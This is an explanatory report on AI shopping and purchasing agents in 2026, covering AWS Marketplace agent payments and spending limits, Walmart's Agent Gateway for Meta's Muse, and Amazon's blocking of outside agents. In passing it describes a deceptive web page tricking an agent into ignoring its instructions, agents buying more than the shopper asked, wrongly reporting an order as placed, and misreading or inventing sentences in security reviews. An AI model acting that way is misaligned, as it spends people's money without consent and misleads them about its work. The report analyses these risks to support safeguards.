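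An employee can also search the marketplace from an outside assistant such as Claude. In May 2026, AWS documented six tools that assistants could use through the Model Context Protocol to search the catalogue, retrieve product details, find related products, research a product on the web, fetch instructions for writing a report and send feedback. An assistant could find out whether a product had a free trial and which security certificates it held. It could not place an order with these tools, but it could provide a link to the page where a person could buy.

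At checkout, agent mode explains how a product is priced and suggests a configuration to suit the budget. It also summarises the licence agreement, helps with tax and billing details, and warns the buyer if the cost is high enough to need a purchase order. The summary will save most buyers from reading the full agreement, but they depend on it to include any unfavourable clauses. For example, a contract that renews for another year unless the customer cancels 60 days ahead could cost the garden centres more than the price difference between two vendors.

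After the purchase, a deployment agent can help install products that come as an Amazon Machine Image, a server template with the software already on it. The agent studies the customer's existing systems and writes an installation plan with an estimated monthly cost. It looks for problems such as unencrypted storage or access rules that let in too many people. The buyer reviews and confirms the plan before anything runs. If the installation fails, the agent removes what it had set up.

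In agent mode, a person therefore confirms both the purchase and the installation, so this mode is the third step of delegation, checkout with approval. Agents that buy without approval use a different system.

### How an agent pays without asking

That system relies on x402, a payment protocol developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It is named after 402, the code a web server sends when something requires payment. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), when an agent tries to open a paid service, the service replies with this code and instructions for buying access. The agent follows the instructions, receives a proof of purchase, and gets access by sending a second request with the proof.

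The agent pays through an AWS service called AgentCore payments. In AWS's first preview of the service, in 2026, developers connected a digital wallet and the service paid in stablecoins, which are digital currencies designed to hold a steady value (AWS, *Agents that transact*, 2026). On AWS Marketplace, the company doesn't need to hold cryptocurrency. Lagonsin reports that AWS adds the purchases to the company's existing bill in US dollars.

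To set this up, a developer connects the agent to the marketplace's catalogue through AgentCore Gateway (unrelated to Walmart's Agent Gateway), configures the payment connection and sets a spending limit. According to The Paypers' *amazon bedrock agentcore payments is now generally available*, the limit applies to a payment session, which covers a single interaction with an agent and has an expiry time. The payment system rejects any request that would take the session over its limit.

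The payment system enforces the limit, so it applies even if the agent loses its instructions or a deceptive web page causes it to ignore them. But the limit doesn't prevent useless purchases that fall within it.

The limit also resets with each session, so an agent with a $50 limit could spend $2,000 a day over 40 sessions. A company would also need to set a budget for the whole account, and Lagonsin notes that agent purchases fall under the billing and budget controls that finance teams already use. AWS records every purchase by an agent in an audit log, which someone at the company can check to find out why a bill was high.

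Some services charge by use, so the agent can't know the price in advance, but it can authorise a maximum. It might allow up to $5 for processing a batch of product photographs and end up paying $3.20.

The main restriction for now is that agents can buy only from sellers who have registered with AWS Marketplace, gone through its usual review and added AWS's x402 software to their products. Neither Haranas nor Lagonsin reports how many sellers have done so. Data seems well suited to this kind of purchase, since an agent may need one set of figures for a single task. AWS added a data category in the same update. In one of Shao's examples, an agent evaluating a start-up as an investment buys funding data from Crunchbase, a company database.

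AWS hasn't published a number for purchases by agents either, but it has published one for searches. Ruba Borno, another AWS vice president, said that agents now make hundreds of thousands of software searches a month, up from about 40,000 a few months earlier, according to the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇's *AWS上线智能体购软功能后AI采购兴起，前置部署工程师需求暴涨* (2026). One agent can run dozens of searches for a single task, so the number of companies using agents may have grown much less. In an interview that Albertson reported on 4 December, two weeks after the launch, Yanchyshyn told theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video studio, that "we're getting pretty close to a world where agents are starting to make purchases". If the interview took place after the launch, few companies had probably bought anything this way by then.

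### The sign-in service

The garden centres' website resembles an example that Yanchyshyn discussed with Shao. A product manager asks an agent to build a company website, and the login page needs a sign-in service from an outside vendor such as Okta. The agent can find a suitable one, but previously it might have had to wait for somebody to approve the purchase before installing and testing the service.

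"You shouldn't have to approve that," Yanchyshyn said. The product manager may not know which sign-in service is best, so their approval adds a delay but little judgement. Yanchyshyn would let the agent sign up for a free trial, and possibly buy a month's access, so it can build a working prototype. With pay-as-you-go pricing, the company can stop paying if the prototype fails.

Suppose the garden centres agree, and write the following rules for their agent. The rules and all the prices are invented.

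- The agent may start free trials.
- It may buy software and data by the month, up to $200 per purchase and $1,000 per month in total.
- The security team reviews any product before it holds real customers' data.
- A manager approves any contract longer than a month.
- The finance department also approves anything above $5,000.

| Purchase | Price | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial of a sign-in service, with made-up users | $0 | The agent starts it |
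| One month of the same service, still with made-up users | $120 | The agent buys it |
| A second month, with real customers logging in | $120 | The security team reviews the vendor first |
| A year of the same service | $1,200 | A manager decides |
| A month of weather data, when the agent has already spent $900 that month | $150 | A person decides, because the total would reach $1,050 |
| A year of customer-service software that stores customers' messages | $18,000 | The security team, a manager and the finance department all decide |

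The annual contract is $240 cheaper than paying monthly for a year, but it still goes to a manager. This is reasonable, since the company would lose most of the $1,200 if it dropped the website in the spring.

The third row is the hardest to enforce because the product, seller and price are the same as in the second row, and only the use has changed. The approval policies that Lagonsin describes depend on the amount and the type of product, so they wouldn't detect when real customers start logging in. The garden centres could require a review for every sign-in service, but then the agent would have to wait before building its prototype, which is the delay that Yanchyshyn wants to remove. Otherwise they have to trust the agent or the product manager to alert the security team before the website opens.

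A first purchase that the company's rules treat as small, like the $120 one, can also determine which vendor gets an expensive contract later. By the time a manager sees the request for an annual contract, the agent has built the login page around one vendor's service and the prototype works. Switching vendors would mean rebuilding part of the site, so the manager will probably approve the agent's choice.

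The vendor would also have to accept x402 payments for the agent to pay for the month without approval. Shao mentions Okta as a typical choice for a login page but doesn't report whether an agent can buy Okta's service this way. If it can't, the agent could still prepare the order in agent mode for a person to confirm.

AWS has also made it easier for people to respond to the purchases that do need their approval. Managers, lawyers and finance staff often have no AWS account, so they had to wait for the IT department to give them access or let a technical colleague approve purchases for them. A company can now set the order in which people approve a purchase and send them the agreement directly. They open it in a browser with a one-time code.

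### Checking a vendor's security

A company can let an agent buy a product without letting anyone use it with customers' data. The IT team normally has to find out how the vendor handles the data first. In a June 2026 survey by the software review site G2, 39% of business software buyers named IT security reviews as the biggest source of delay after choosing a vendor. Shao, who reports the survey, doesn't give the number of respondents. A faster review would therefore not remove the biggest delay for the other 61%.

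Adam Markowitz, who runs the compliance company Drata, told Shao that a single review can mean checking a vendor against 50 to 60 requirements, which might come from a 100-line questionnaire. The list is growing because most vendors now use AI in their products, and buyers have new questions about it. For instance, the garden centres might ask whether a vendor trains its models on customers' data.

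Much of the evidence comes from documents the vendor already has. The best known is the SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's security controls. Without an agent, the security team requests the report, reads it, asks the vendor about anything it leaves out and records the answers in a spreadsheet. Markowitz says this has meant weeks of emails and that "the agent takes that down to minutes".

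The agent collects the documents the vendor shares and goes through the buyer's requirements one at a time. For each one, it reaches a conclusion and quotes the passage that supports it. Suppose the garden centres require vendors to delete customers' data within 30 days of the end of a contract. The agent might mark the requirement as met and quote a sentence from the vendor's policy, "We delete customer records within 30 days of termination," which a reviewer can check in a few seconds.

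The quotation makes it easy to catch an agent that has misread or invented a sentence, but it is less helpful if the agent has overlooked something. Another page of the same policy might say that the vendor keeps backup copies for 90 days, and the reviewer would only learn this by reading the rest of the document. Small error rates also add up over a long review. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, a review of 55 requirements would contain about one error on average. The reviewer then has to decide whether to check all 55 or only those where an error would do the most damage.

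AWS worked with Drata and its competitor Vanta to build this kind of check into the marketplace. The new tool, which AWS calls a trust agent, gathers compliance documents from participating vendors and matches them to the buyer's requirements. Vendors that don't take part will presumably still get the questionnaire.

Vanta also sells "trust centers", pages where vendors publish their security evidence. Vanta reports that its customers have streamlined "up to 87%" of their security reviews this way. That figure is a maximum, and "streamlined" could mean that a review was avoided entirely or that it took fewer emails. It also measures the work of the vendors answering the questions, and buyers still have to decide whether the answers are good enough.

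Those vendors pay Vanta for the pages that hold their evidence, which gives Vanta a reason to present it well. The evidence may still be accurate, and the SOC 2 report comes from an outside auditor. But the garden centres would be relying on documents that the vendor chose to share, and an agent that reads them quickly cannot detect what the vendor left out.

### The case for speed

Yanchyshyn's main argument for letting agents buy is that AI tools can change from one week to the next. If a purchase takes three months to get through security, legal and budget approval, the company may end up with an outdated product. "People can't wait three months to get access to the latest one," he told Shao. He said speed matters most in the current climate, and that the buyer is responsible for setting the guardrails. But a company's own rules may not settle who is legally responsible when an agent buys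 the wrong thing.

The argument is convincing for the garden centres' prototype. The purchase costs $120, the company can cancel after a month and no customer's data is at risk, so a mistake would cost little. A long approval process could easily cost more in staff time than the product. The argument is much weaker for a three-year contract. If AI products do go out of date within weeks, a company has more reason to think carefully before it commits to one for years.

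Bill Fitzgerald, who manages Vanta's partnerships, similarly expects agents to make more of the small, frequent purchases entirely on their own, but says that for deals worth seven, eight or nine figures, "you're always going to have a human in the loop". That leaves open how companies will handle purchases between a $120 subscription and a $1 million contract. The garden centres set their thresholds at $200 and $5,000, but a bank might choose very different amounts.

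Everyone quoted here in favour of faster buying profits from it. Drata and Vanta sell tools that shorten security reviews, and AWS charges sellers a fee on marketplace sales. *AWS Marketplace Lowers Partner Fees In ‘Game-Changer’ Channel Move* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in October AWS cut its fee on consultants' custom offers for professional services from 2.5% to 0.5%. On a $200,000 project, AWS would now collect $1,000 instead of $5,000. But Jay Modh, who heads a consulting firm that sells through the marketplace, expects AWS to earn more overall, partly because the projects lead customers to use more of its cloud. Yanchyshyn's interview with theCUBE is also part of a series that SiliconANGLE produces with AWS.

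Chen told Haranas that buyers report finding products 70% faster and spending 60% less time on procurement when they use AWS Marketplace. These figures cover the whole marketplace, including purchases made without an agent, so they don't show how much time agents save. Chen also didn't say what the buyers were comparing AWS Marketplace with.

Chief financial officers (CFOs) have been more cautious. When AWS opened its category for AI agents in July 2025, PYMNTS's *AWS Unveils AI Agent Marketplace as ‘One-Stop Shop’ for Enterprise Deployment* cited its own research from that month, in which CFOs worried that agents could go "off-script". That research predates the new spending controls, which address part of the worry by preventing an agent from spending more than its session allows. An agent can still buy the wrong product within its limit, and the company depends on its own rules and on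 someone noticing the mistake.

### Amazon Business

The x402 purchases on AWS Marketplace cover software, data and similar digital products, so an agent can't use them to order paper towels or printer ink from Amazon Business.

Amazon Business has controls that would matter if an agent filled a company's cart. Its Guided Buying feature lets companies write policies that steer employees towards certain products and sellers and set limits on their orders, according to Amazon Business' *Buying Policies and Approvals*. A second feature, Approvals, sends orders to one or more reviewers the company has chosen.

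When a cart needs approval, Amazon notifies the approvers by email and on their dashboard, and holds the prices and stock for seven days, including weekends, as Amazon Business' *Approving Requests* (2025) explains. Each approver has to respond within that time. If a garden centre orders $300 of plant labels just as its only approver leaves for a fortnight, the hold will end before anyone has looked at the order.

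An agent could save the employee the work of finding the labels, but it wouldn't make the approver respond any sooner. To get the labels faster, the company would have to let small orders through without approval. It could do that today for its human employees, and any limit it already gives them would be a natural starting point for an agent.

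## How does Walmart let other companies' agents shop?

Walmart gives each outside agent its own identity in the customer's account and a direct connection to the store's systems. In return, the agent has to follow Walmart's rules and stay within the permissions the customer sets. Meta's Muse began shopping this way in late November 2026, a few days before Black Friday.

Walmart connects other companies' agents through its Agent Gateway, identifies them with Agent Profiles, and states the rules for them in a set of terms. It presented all three in October as its answer to two problems with agents that were already shopping on its website.

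### What goes wrong on the website

An agent in a browser signs in as the customer, so its orders are mixed with the customer's own "without any differentiation", in Walmart's words, quoted by Rijo. A woman who finds a case of markers in her order history can't tell whether she, her husband or an agent bought it.

The shared login also makes it hard to give an agent less freedom than the customer has. Walmart can't tell the agent from the customer, so it can't set a lower spending limit for the agent or require approval only for its orders. The surest way for the customer to stop the agent is to change the password, which the rest of the family then needs. Sparky's recommendations could also get worse if it treated an agent's mistaken purchase as the household's usual brand.

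Walmart also complains that agents get stuck on pages made for people. A person who sees a spinning wheel after pressing "Place order" usually checks their email for a confirmation. An agent might press the button again and order everything twice, or give up and tell the customer the order went through.

### Connecting an agent

The Gateway lets an agent skip those pages. Approved assistants can use it to search, fill a cart, place orders and track deliveries, according to 虎嗅网's *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Because the agent identifies itself, Walmart can check what the customer has allowed before charging anyone.

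Setting this up takes a few steps:

1. The customer starts in the agent's own app, for example by asking Muse to find something at Walmart. The first time an agent shops through the Gateway, Walmart automatically creates an Agent Profile for it.
2. The customer signs in to Walmart, authorises the agent and links the profile to the account.
3. The customer decides whether to approve every purchase or let the agent buy up to a spending limit.
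4. From then on, the agent's purchases appear separately from the customer's own. The customer can turn off the agent's access or delete its profile at any time.

The Walmart sign-in matters most for security. In connections of this kind, the store usually gives the app a token, a long string of characters that allows limited access to the account, so the app never needs the password. The store can cancel the token without affecting anyone else who uses the account, so a family doesn't have to change its password to remove one agent.

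Cancelling access only prevents new orders, so the customer would still have to cancel or return anything the agent had already bought. A customer who expects to return something may prefer to turn the agent off without deleting its profile, at least until they know whether that would also delete its order history.

KSL reports that customers don't need Walmart+, the company's paid membership, to use these tools. They can also register several agents, each with its own profile. A profile identifies the software but not the person who gave the instruction. If a couple shares a Walmart account and a Muse account, the history will show that Muse bought the headphones but not which partner asked for them.

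### What the agent can see

An agent never receives the customer's card details and can't change the payment method, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). Walmart takes the payment itself. A fraudulent web page that tricks the agent therefore can't get the customer's card number from it.

It could still spend the customer's money at Walmart, within its permissions. The potential harm depends partly on whether an agent can change the delivery address, which EconoTimes doesn't mention. The customer can probably return an unwanted $90 order that arrives at their own house, but sending it to a stranger's house would be theft.

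Purchase history is harder to protect, because a shopping agent is much more useful if it knows what the customer normally buys. Walmart lets an agent find familiar items without seeing the rest of the customer's history. Suppose a customer asks for milk and her usual bread. In the simplest design, the agent would pass her request to Walmart, which would look up her past orders on its own systems and return only the matching products. The agent would learn that she drinks oat milk and buys a seeded loaf, but not that she bought a pregnancy test in March.

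This protects someone who uses an agent occasionally better than someone who uses it every week. An agent that does the weekly shop collects information about the household's habits with each new product it orders. After forty different items, it has much of the information the history would have shown, at least about groceries.

The agent's maker may also hold the conversation that led to each order, which can reveal more than a receipt. A customer who writes "I need a cream for my son's eczema" tells Meta who the cream is for and why. According to AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), a summary of news coverage, Meta says it runs Muse in a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) for each user and doesn't share these machines with its advertising system. Customers have to trust Meta on this, because Walmart's limits apply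 only to the data Walmart shares.

### Approval or a spending limit

By default, the customer must approve every purchase an agent makes. Customers can instead set a spending limit (Walmart's examples are $50, $100 and $200) and let the agent buy on its own within it. EconoTimes reports that Walmart may still ask the customer to confirm an order within the limit.

That extra check could catch a strange purchase, such as six identical blenders. But with it, a customer who has set a limit can't be sure the agent will finish an order without her. For example, her groceries may not arrive if she is on a plane when Walmart asks her to confirm the order.

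How well the spending limit protects a customer depends on the period it covers, which Walmart left open in October. With a $100 limit, an agent could place ten $90 orders in a month if the limit applied to each order, but only one if it applied to the whole month.

| Period of the $100 limit | Ten $90 orders on one day | One $90 order a day for ten days | Most the agent could spend in a 30-day month |
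|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | All ten go through: $900 | All ten go through: $900 | No maximum |
| Per day | One goes through: $90 | All ten go through: $900 | $3,000 |
| Per month | One goes through: $90 | One goes through: $90 | $100 |

A limit per order protects the customer from a single expensive mistake, such as a $600 television. It does little against an agent that repeats a small mistake, and an agent could avoid it by splitting a $180 order in two. A monthly limit stops both, but it has to be high enough to cover regular shopping. A family that spends $90 a week on groceries would need a limit of at least $360 for four weeks, and the agent could then spend all of it on one order.

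Walmart compares a profile to adding a cardholder to a credit card, where the account holder sets a limit and tracks the spending. This weakly suggests that the limit is a running total. Card limits normally apply to a balance that builds up over many purchases, so a customer taking the comparison literally would expect the tenth $90 order to fail. But Walmart also offers the limit as the alternative to approving each purchase, which would fit a limit on each order just as well.

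Customers could set a spending limit for Muse by early December, but Walmart does not appear to have said publicly by then whether the limit applies to each order or to the total. Until it does, it is safer to assume that the limit applies to each order and that nothing caps the total. It is also safer for customers with several agents to add up their limits, because if each profile has its own, two agents with $100 each could spend $200 between them.

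### The terms for agents

The terms forbid an agent from going beyond what the shopper intends. If the shopper asks for paper plates and the agent adds napkins and balloons, it has broken this rule even if the total is only $30.

Walmart is badly placed to notice when an agent buys more than the customer asked for. It receives an order for plates, napkins and balloons, but the customer made the request for plates in a conversation with Muse. Unless Meta shares that conversation, Walmart will mostly learn of a breach when a customer complains or returns something. Some cases would be hard to judge even with the full conversation. For example, a request to "get what we need for the party" might well cover balloons.

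Walmart says it will block agents that break its rules, which also apply at Sam's Club. Blocking is severe because it also affects customers whose orders were fine. A small developer could lose most of its business if Walmart blocked its agent. Walmart may hesitate longer to block Meta's agent, because it would be turning away a very popular app.

Walmart can also carry out the threat more easily in the Gateway than on the website, because an agent in the Gateway has to identify itself and Walmart can close its connection. On the website, an agent that uses a browser and the customer's password can look much like the customer. Amazon accuses Perplexity of exploiting this resemblance, and their dispute has gone to court.

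For its part, Walmart has committed to showing agents the same prices as people and displaying any offers and fees before the purchase. "We price products, not people," the company said, according to EconoTimes. Without the pricing promise, customers might worry that a store would charge more when it knew an agent was buying and no person was looking at the price.

The agent also needs to check fees, because a customer who has let it buy without her approval won't have a chance to catch a delivery charge that takes the order over her budget.

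Customers can use Walmart's normal returns process when an agent doesn't act as intended, for example to return unused balloons. It is harder to say who pays for a mistake when the customer can't return the item.

### What was live by early December

Walmart promised Agent Profiles "in the next month", a period that ended on Saturday 21 November if counted from the announcement. On 16 November, 虎嗅网 still described the profiles as something Walmart was preparing. On Monday 23 November, The Verge reported that Walmart was rolling out a live version of the Gateway, according to KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping*. The opening of Walmart's news release the next day, carried by Targeted News Service, told customers they could shop the Black Friday deals through Muse "starting today".

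Strictly speaking, the profiles were two or three days late, but this hardly matters because they were ready for Black Friday on 27 November.

KBY Technologies describes Muse as the first agent that can buy at Walmart with its own profile and spending limit. It is less clear who else uses the Gateway. Walmart designed it for ChatGPT and Gemini too, and had already listed both among its "conversational commerce integrations" in October. But an assistant can show Walmart's products without a profile that lets it buy them. Other companies can ask for access on Walmart's website, so some may be testing the Gateway without announcing it.

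To use Muse at Walmart, a customer opens the Muse app, signs in to a Walmart account and makes a request. AiSeek reports that Muse can look for products, compare them and search for deals, and that customers can review the orders it places. Walmart called finding and buying products this way "one experience" in its release, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026).

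Suppose a customer asks Muse for a drawing tablet under $150 and Muse finds one reduced to $129. By default, Muse has to wait for her approval, and the tablet may sell out before she looks at her phone. With a $200 limit, Muse can order it straight away, unless Walmart asks for confirmation. With a $100 limit, Muse can't buy the tablet on its own, and presumably Walmart would either ask the customer or refuse the order.

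Walmart's example limits suit routine weekly purchases better than Black Friday shopping. All three amounts would cover a small present or a modest grocery order, but many of the discounts people wait for are on televisions and laptops that cost more than $200. Customers may also want to see those before they pay. With routine purchases, a mistake costs little and approving every order soon becomes a chore.

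### The earlier connections to ChatGPT and Gemini

Walmart had already made separate arrangements with OpenAI and Google. In October 2025, it announced a plan with OpenAI to let customers buy its products inside ChatGPT through a feature called Instant Checkout. Walmart suggested using it to plan meals or restock household essentials. By March 2026, Walmart was moving from Instant Checkout to Sparky inside ChatGPT, with customers paying on Walmart's own site.

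The partnership with Google followed on 11 January 2026. It uses Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared standard for sales through AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Teams With Google to Promote ‘Agent-Led Commerce’*. Customers who find a product in Gemini can link their Walmart account. Walmart (2026) said it would then recommend items to go with the product, based on the customer's past purchases online and in its stores. It would also apply Walmart+ or Sam's Club membership benefits and combine the order with anything already in the customer's cart.

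Combining carts is convenient because someone with detergent in her Walmart cart who finds a tent through Gemini can order both together. But it is hard to reconcile with Agent Profiles, which keep an agent's purchases separate from the customer's. If Muse added a tent to a cart that already held the detergent, Walmart would have to decide whose order it was and whether the detergent counted towards Muse's spending limit.

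The arrangements with Google and OpenAI also involve Sparky in sales that begin outside Walmart. Walmart executive Daniel Danker said that both companies' agents ultimately work with Sparky, according to Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*. He described Gemini as a partner for "our AI agent", but said it was "very early days" for the integrations with both companies. A customer planning a camping trip might ask Gemini what to take, while Sparky helps choose the tent. Constellation Research suggests that Walmart could be co-opting the AI platforms instead of losing business to them.

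That makes an outside agent less independent of the store than it looks. Manic (2026) argues similarly about Muse in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*. Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. If Walmart stocks sixty tents and sends Muse eight, Muse can compare those eight carefully, but the best tent for the customer may be among the other fifty-two.

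## Why does Amazon block outside agents when other retailers admit them?

Amazon says it blocks outside agents because they enter its store without permission, don't identify themselves and put customers' accounts at risk. Some of these complaints are reasonable, but other retailers face the same problems and admit agents that meet certain conditions. Amazon also has more to lose. It earns about $78 billion a year from advertising, some of which depends on people looking at its pages, and its customers are used to coming to the store themselves.

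### What happened in September

Meta released Muse in early September 2026 without telling Amazon that the agent would shop in its store, according to Amazon. Amazon asked Meta to remove its site from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Bishop (2026) broke the news on GeekWire that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

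People who sent Muse to Amazon now saw a pop-up that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use," with a statement that customers had agreed to those conditions. That agreement also matters in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

Meta did not respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked for comment. The best guides to its position are its launch announcement for Muse and remarks its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made in October.

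Besides blocking Meta's Muse, Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon might therefore keep blocking Muse even if Meta fixed every fault Amazon sees in it.

### Permission

Amazon mainly argues that Meta needed its consent. Spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg that apps that buy from other businesses on customers' behalf should "operate openly" and accept a business's decision not to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies.

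The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app typically lists a restaurant's dishes, takes the customer's money and sends a courier, so the restaurant may get the blame when a meal arrives cold. Muse uses the customer's Amazon account, and Amazon charges her card and delivers the parcel as usual.

In *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant*, the technology writer Gruber (2026) suggests that a human personal assistant is the closer comparison. If he told one to buy something at Amazon, the assistant would do it, and Amazon seemingly couldn't prevent it. But he also thinks it is normal for a company to keep unauthorised software out of its store, and he suspects Meta does the same on Facebook and Instagram.

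Amazon also has a better reason to object to Muse than to a human assistant, who learns what one household buys. More than 10 million people have set up Muse, so Meta could learn what millions of people buy at Amazon, at what prices and how often.

Amazon has not always followed Hendrickson's principle. Its Buy for Me feature did not operate openly, because it listed small shops that had never agreed to take part. However, Amazon says it removes any shop that asks, whereas Meta refused a similar request from Amazon.

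### Identification

Amazon told GeekWire that Muse doesn't identify itself when it browses. This is a fair complaint, since a store can't easily apply separate rules to an agent it can't recognise. But Amazon had already asked Meta to leave, so identifying itself would only have made Muse easier to block.

Amazon recognised Muse anyway. It hasn't explained how, but TechSpot notes that Muse runs on virtual machines in Meta's cloud. Its visits would then come from a data centre, unlike those of most human shoppers. An assistant in a browser on the customer's own laptop would be harder to detect.

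### Passwords and account data

Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Both statements can be true, although TechSpot sees a partial contradiction. Meta says that whatever a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. In that case, Meta would be storing the password, but the language model would never read it.

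This design protects the password from a fraudulent web page that tricks the agent, because the model doesn't have the password. It helps much less if a hacker breaks into the storage.

Some experts also have privacy concerns about Muse's features, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). But Amazon could remove much of the password problem by giving approved agents their own limited access, as Walmart does. It has no obligation to do so, but without that access an agent needs the customer's login to buy anything, so the danger Amazon describes comes partly from its own decision not to provide it.

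Amazon also told Business Insider that Muse scrapes, or automatically copies, data from customers' accounts. It complained too that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages, so customers see products that aren't matched to their history. These complaints are in some tension, because an agent that had copied a customer's past orders could use them to personalise its suggestions, though Muse may collect the data and use it poorly.

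Suppose the aunt always buys the same brand of markers for her nephew. Amazon's page would probably show her that brand near the top, while Muse might suggest a cheaper one. Muse's suggestion is worse for her if she forgot to tell it the brand and better if she wanted to save money. She can stop using Muse if she dislikes its suggestions, so the risk of a worse suggestion is a weak reason for Amazon to make that choice for her.

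### Is the experience good enough?

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made a similar argument to analysts on 29 October, without naming Muse. He said few customers do much shopping through outside agents, because the experience is "still not great" and going straight to a shop is just as easy. He may be right, but customers usually abandon an inconvenient tool even if nobody blocks it.

Zuckerberg described Muse very differently. More than a quarter of its users have used it to shop, and the average purchase is over $200, according to *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026). If 2.5 million people had each made one $200 purchase, they would have spent $500 million. The actual total could be lower or higher, because some shoppers may only have looked at products and others may have bought several times.

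Even $500 million in Muse purchases would equal only about 0.4% of Amazon's North American sales in the third quarter, which were $112.9 billion (Amazon, 2026). That would still be a lot of shopping for an app less than two months old, so Jassy and Zuckerberg could both be describing the same market accurately.

### What Amazon earns from people looking

Sellers pay Amazon to show their products prominently. Someone who searches for markers may see several sponsored sets before the ordinary results, and the seller usually pays when the shopper clicks on one. An agent has a request to fulfil, so it might skip the sponsored sets. It might also open one to check the price, and Amazon would then charge the seller for a click that no person made. If agents did much of the shopping, sellers would probably pay less for these ads. Herrera calls Muse a threat to Amazon for this reason.

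Amazon's advertising sales were $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 11% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Rijo's *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (2026) uses the company's figures to calculate a total of $78.0 billion for the last twelve months.

Advertising made up only 9.7% of Amazon's sales in the quarter, but it probably accounts for a much larger share of profit, because showing an ad costs far less than storing and delivering a parcel. Amazon doesn't publish its advertising profit. Its North American and international businesses, which include the stores and their ads, had a combined operating profit of $10.3 billion, and advertising revenue was almost twice that. If more than about 52% of advertising revenue was profit, the rest of those two businesses lost money overall.

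Agents threaten only part of this revenue. The $78.0 billion also includes ads on Prime Video, which someone who shops with Muse may still watch, and ads that Amazon places on other companies' sites and apps. Amazon doesn't report separately how much comes from ads in its store.

Agents have not visibly reduced Amazon's advertising revenue so far. Advertising growth fell from 26% in the second quarter to 12% in the third, excluding changes in exchange rates. Amazon attributes the slowdown mainly to the timing of Prime Day, its annual sale, which moved into the second quarter in most large countries. Jassy said outside agents were not the cause, and the timing is consistent with that, since Muse had access to the store for less than three weeks of the quarter.

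### Customer data and fees

When the aunt compares markers on Amazon's site, the company can record what she searched for, which sets she opened and which she rejected. If Muse does the comparing, Amazon sees the pages the agent loads and perhaps an order. Her reasons are in her conversation with Muse, where she might write that she prefers the $31 set but can't afford it until payday. Sellers would like to know that. Gruber expects Amazon not to "sit back" while Meta's software collects purchasing data from its store.

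Amazon would also have to handle the return if Muse picked the wrong markers. It might not know whether the aunt had changed her mind or the agent had misunderstood her.

In a follow-up article, *Amazon's fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) asks who will pay whom when an agent does the buying. A company whose agent brings in customers could charge stores for each sale. PYMNTS reports that 80% of merchants in its own trade research expect to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents. That figure measures what merchants expect rather than what they pay, and it counts everyone who expects a fee, whatever its size.

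An agent's fee can be worth paying for one store but not for another. Suppose the agent's maker charged 3% (an invented rate), or $6 on a $200 order. A shop the customer had never heard of might happily pay $6 to gain her. But if she would have bought from Amazon anyway, Amazon would lose $6 and the chance to show her ads.

### Why Walmart might reach a different answer

Walmart sells advertising too, so ads alone don't explain why Amazon blocks outside agents and Walmart admits them. A bigger factor may be how many customers would come back and shop for themselves if the retailer blocked their agent.

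Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a store earns $8 on each order a person places herself, including $5 from ads, and $3 on each order an agent places. A hundred Muse users each want to buy something. If the store admits Muse and gets all their orders, it earns $300. If it blocks Muse, it earns $8 from each user who orders from the store herself and nothing from the rest. Blocking is more profitable if at least 38 of the hundred still order there.

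Amazon can plausibly expect that many shoppers to come back, because its customers have addresses and cards saved there and many pay for Prime. A store that would get back only 20 shoppers would earn $160 by blocking Muse, so it should let the agent in.

The example leaves out customers who would normally visit the store themselves but start sending an agent once the store allows it. The store loses $5 on each of these orders, and Amazon has many customers who could switch. But Amazon can't count on people coming back forever. If they get used to giving all their shopping to an agent, they may accept whichever store it can use. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some analysts, including Justin Post of Bank of America, see Muse as a test for Amazon.

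Shopify has even less reason to resist outside agents. It provides the software behind many independent online shops and earns money when they do well, whether a customer arrives through a search engine, an advert or an agent. Many of those shops are too small for people to visit out of habit.

### Rules at five companies

Home Depot, the home improvement chain, will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they are acting for, says its chief information officer, Angie Brown, according to PYMNTS. Amazon might be expected to like this condition, since it lets a store block a badly behaved agent without blocking others. The store also knows whose order it is, which helps if the payment turns out to be fraudulent.

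An agent could identify itself by sending its name with each request, but any other program could send the same name. A digital signature is more reliable. The agent's maker signs each request with a secret key, and the store uses a matching public key to check that the request came from that company. The customer could prove her identity by signing in at the store, as she does at Walmart. Home Depot was still in talks with Meta in late October about how Muse should identify itself.

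Best Buy, the electronics chain, and Shopify have both joined Walmart as Meta's partners for Muse, according to Herrera.

| Company | Rule for outside agents | Muse's position |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Admits approved agents through its Agent Gateway, within permissions the customer sets | Partner by late October |
| Home Depot | Admits agents that identify themselves and their customer | In talks in late October |
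| Best Buy | Welcomes Muse under a partnership with Meta | Partner by late October |
| Shopify (software for online shops) | Welcomes Muse under a partnership with Meta | Partner by late October |
| Amazon | Bars agents it has not authorised | Blocked since 20 September |

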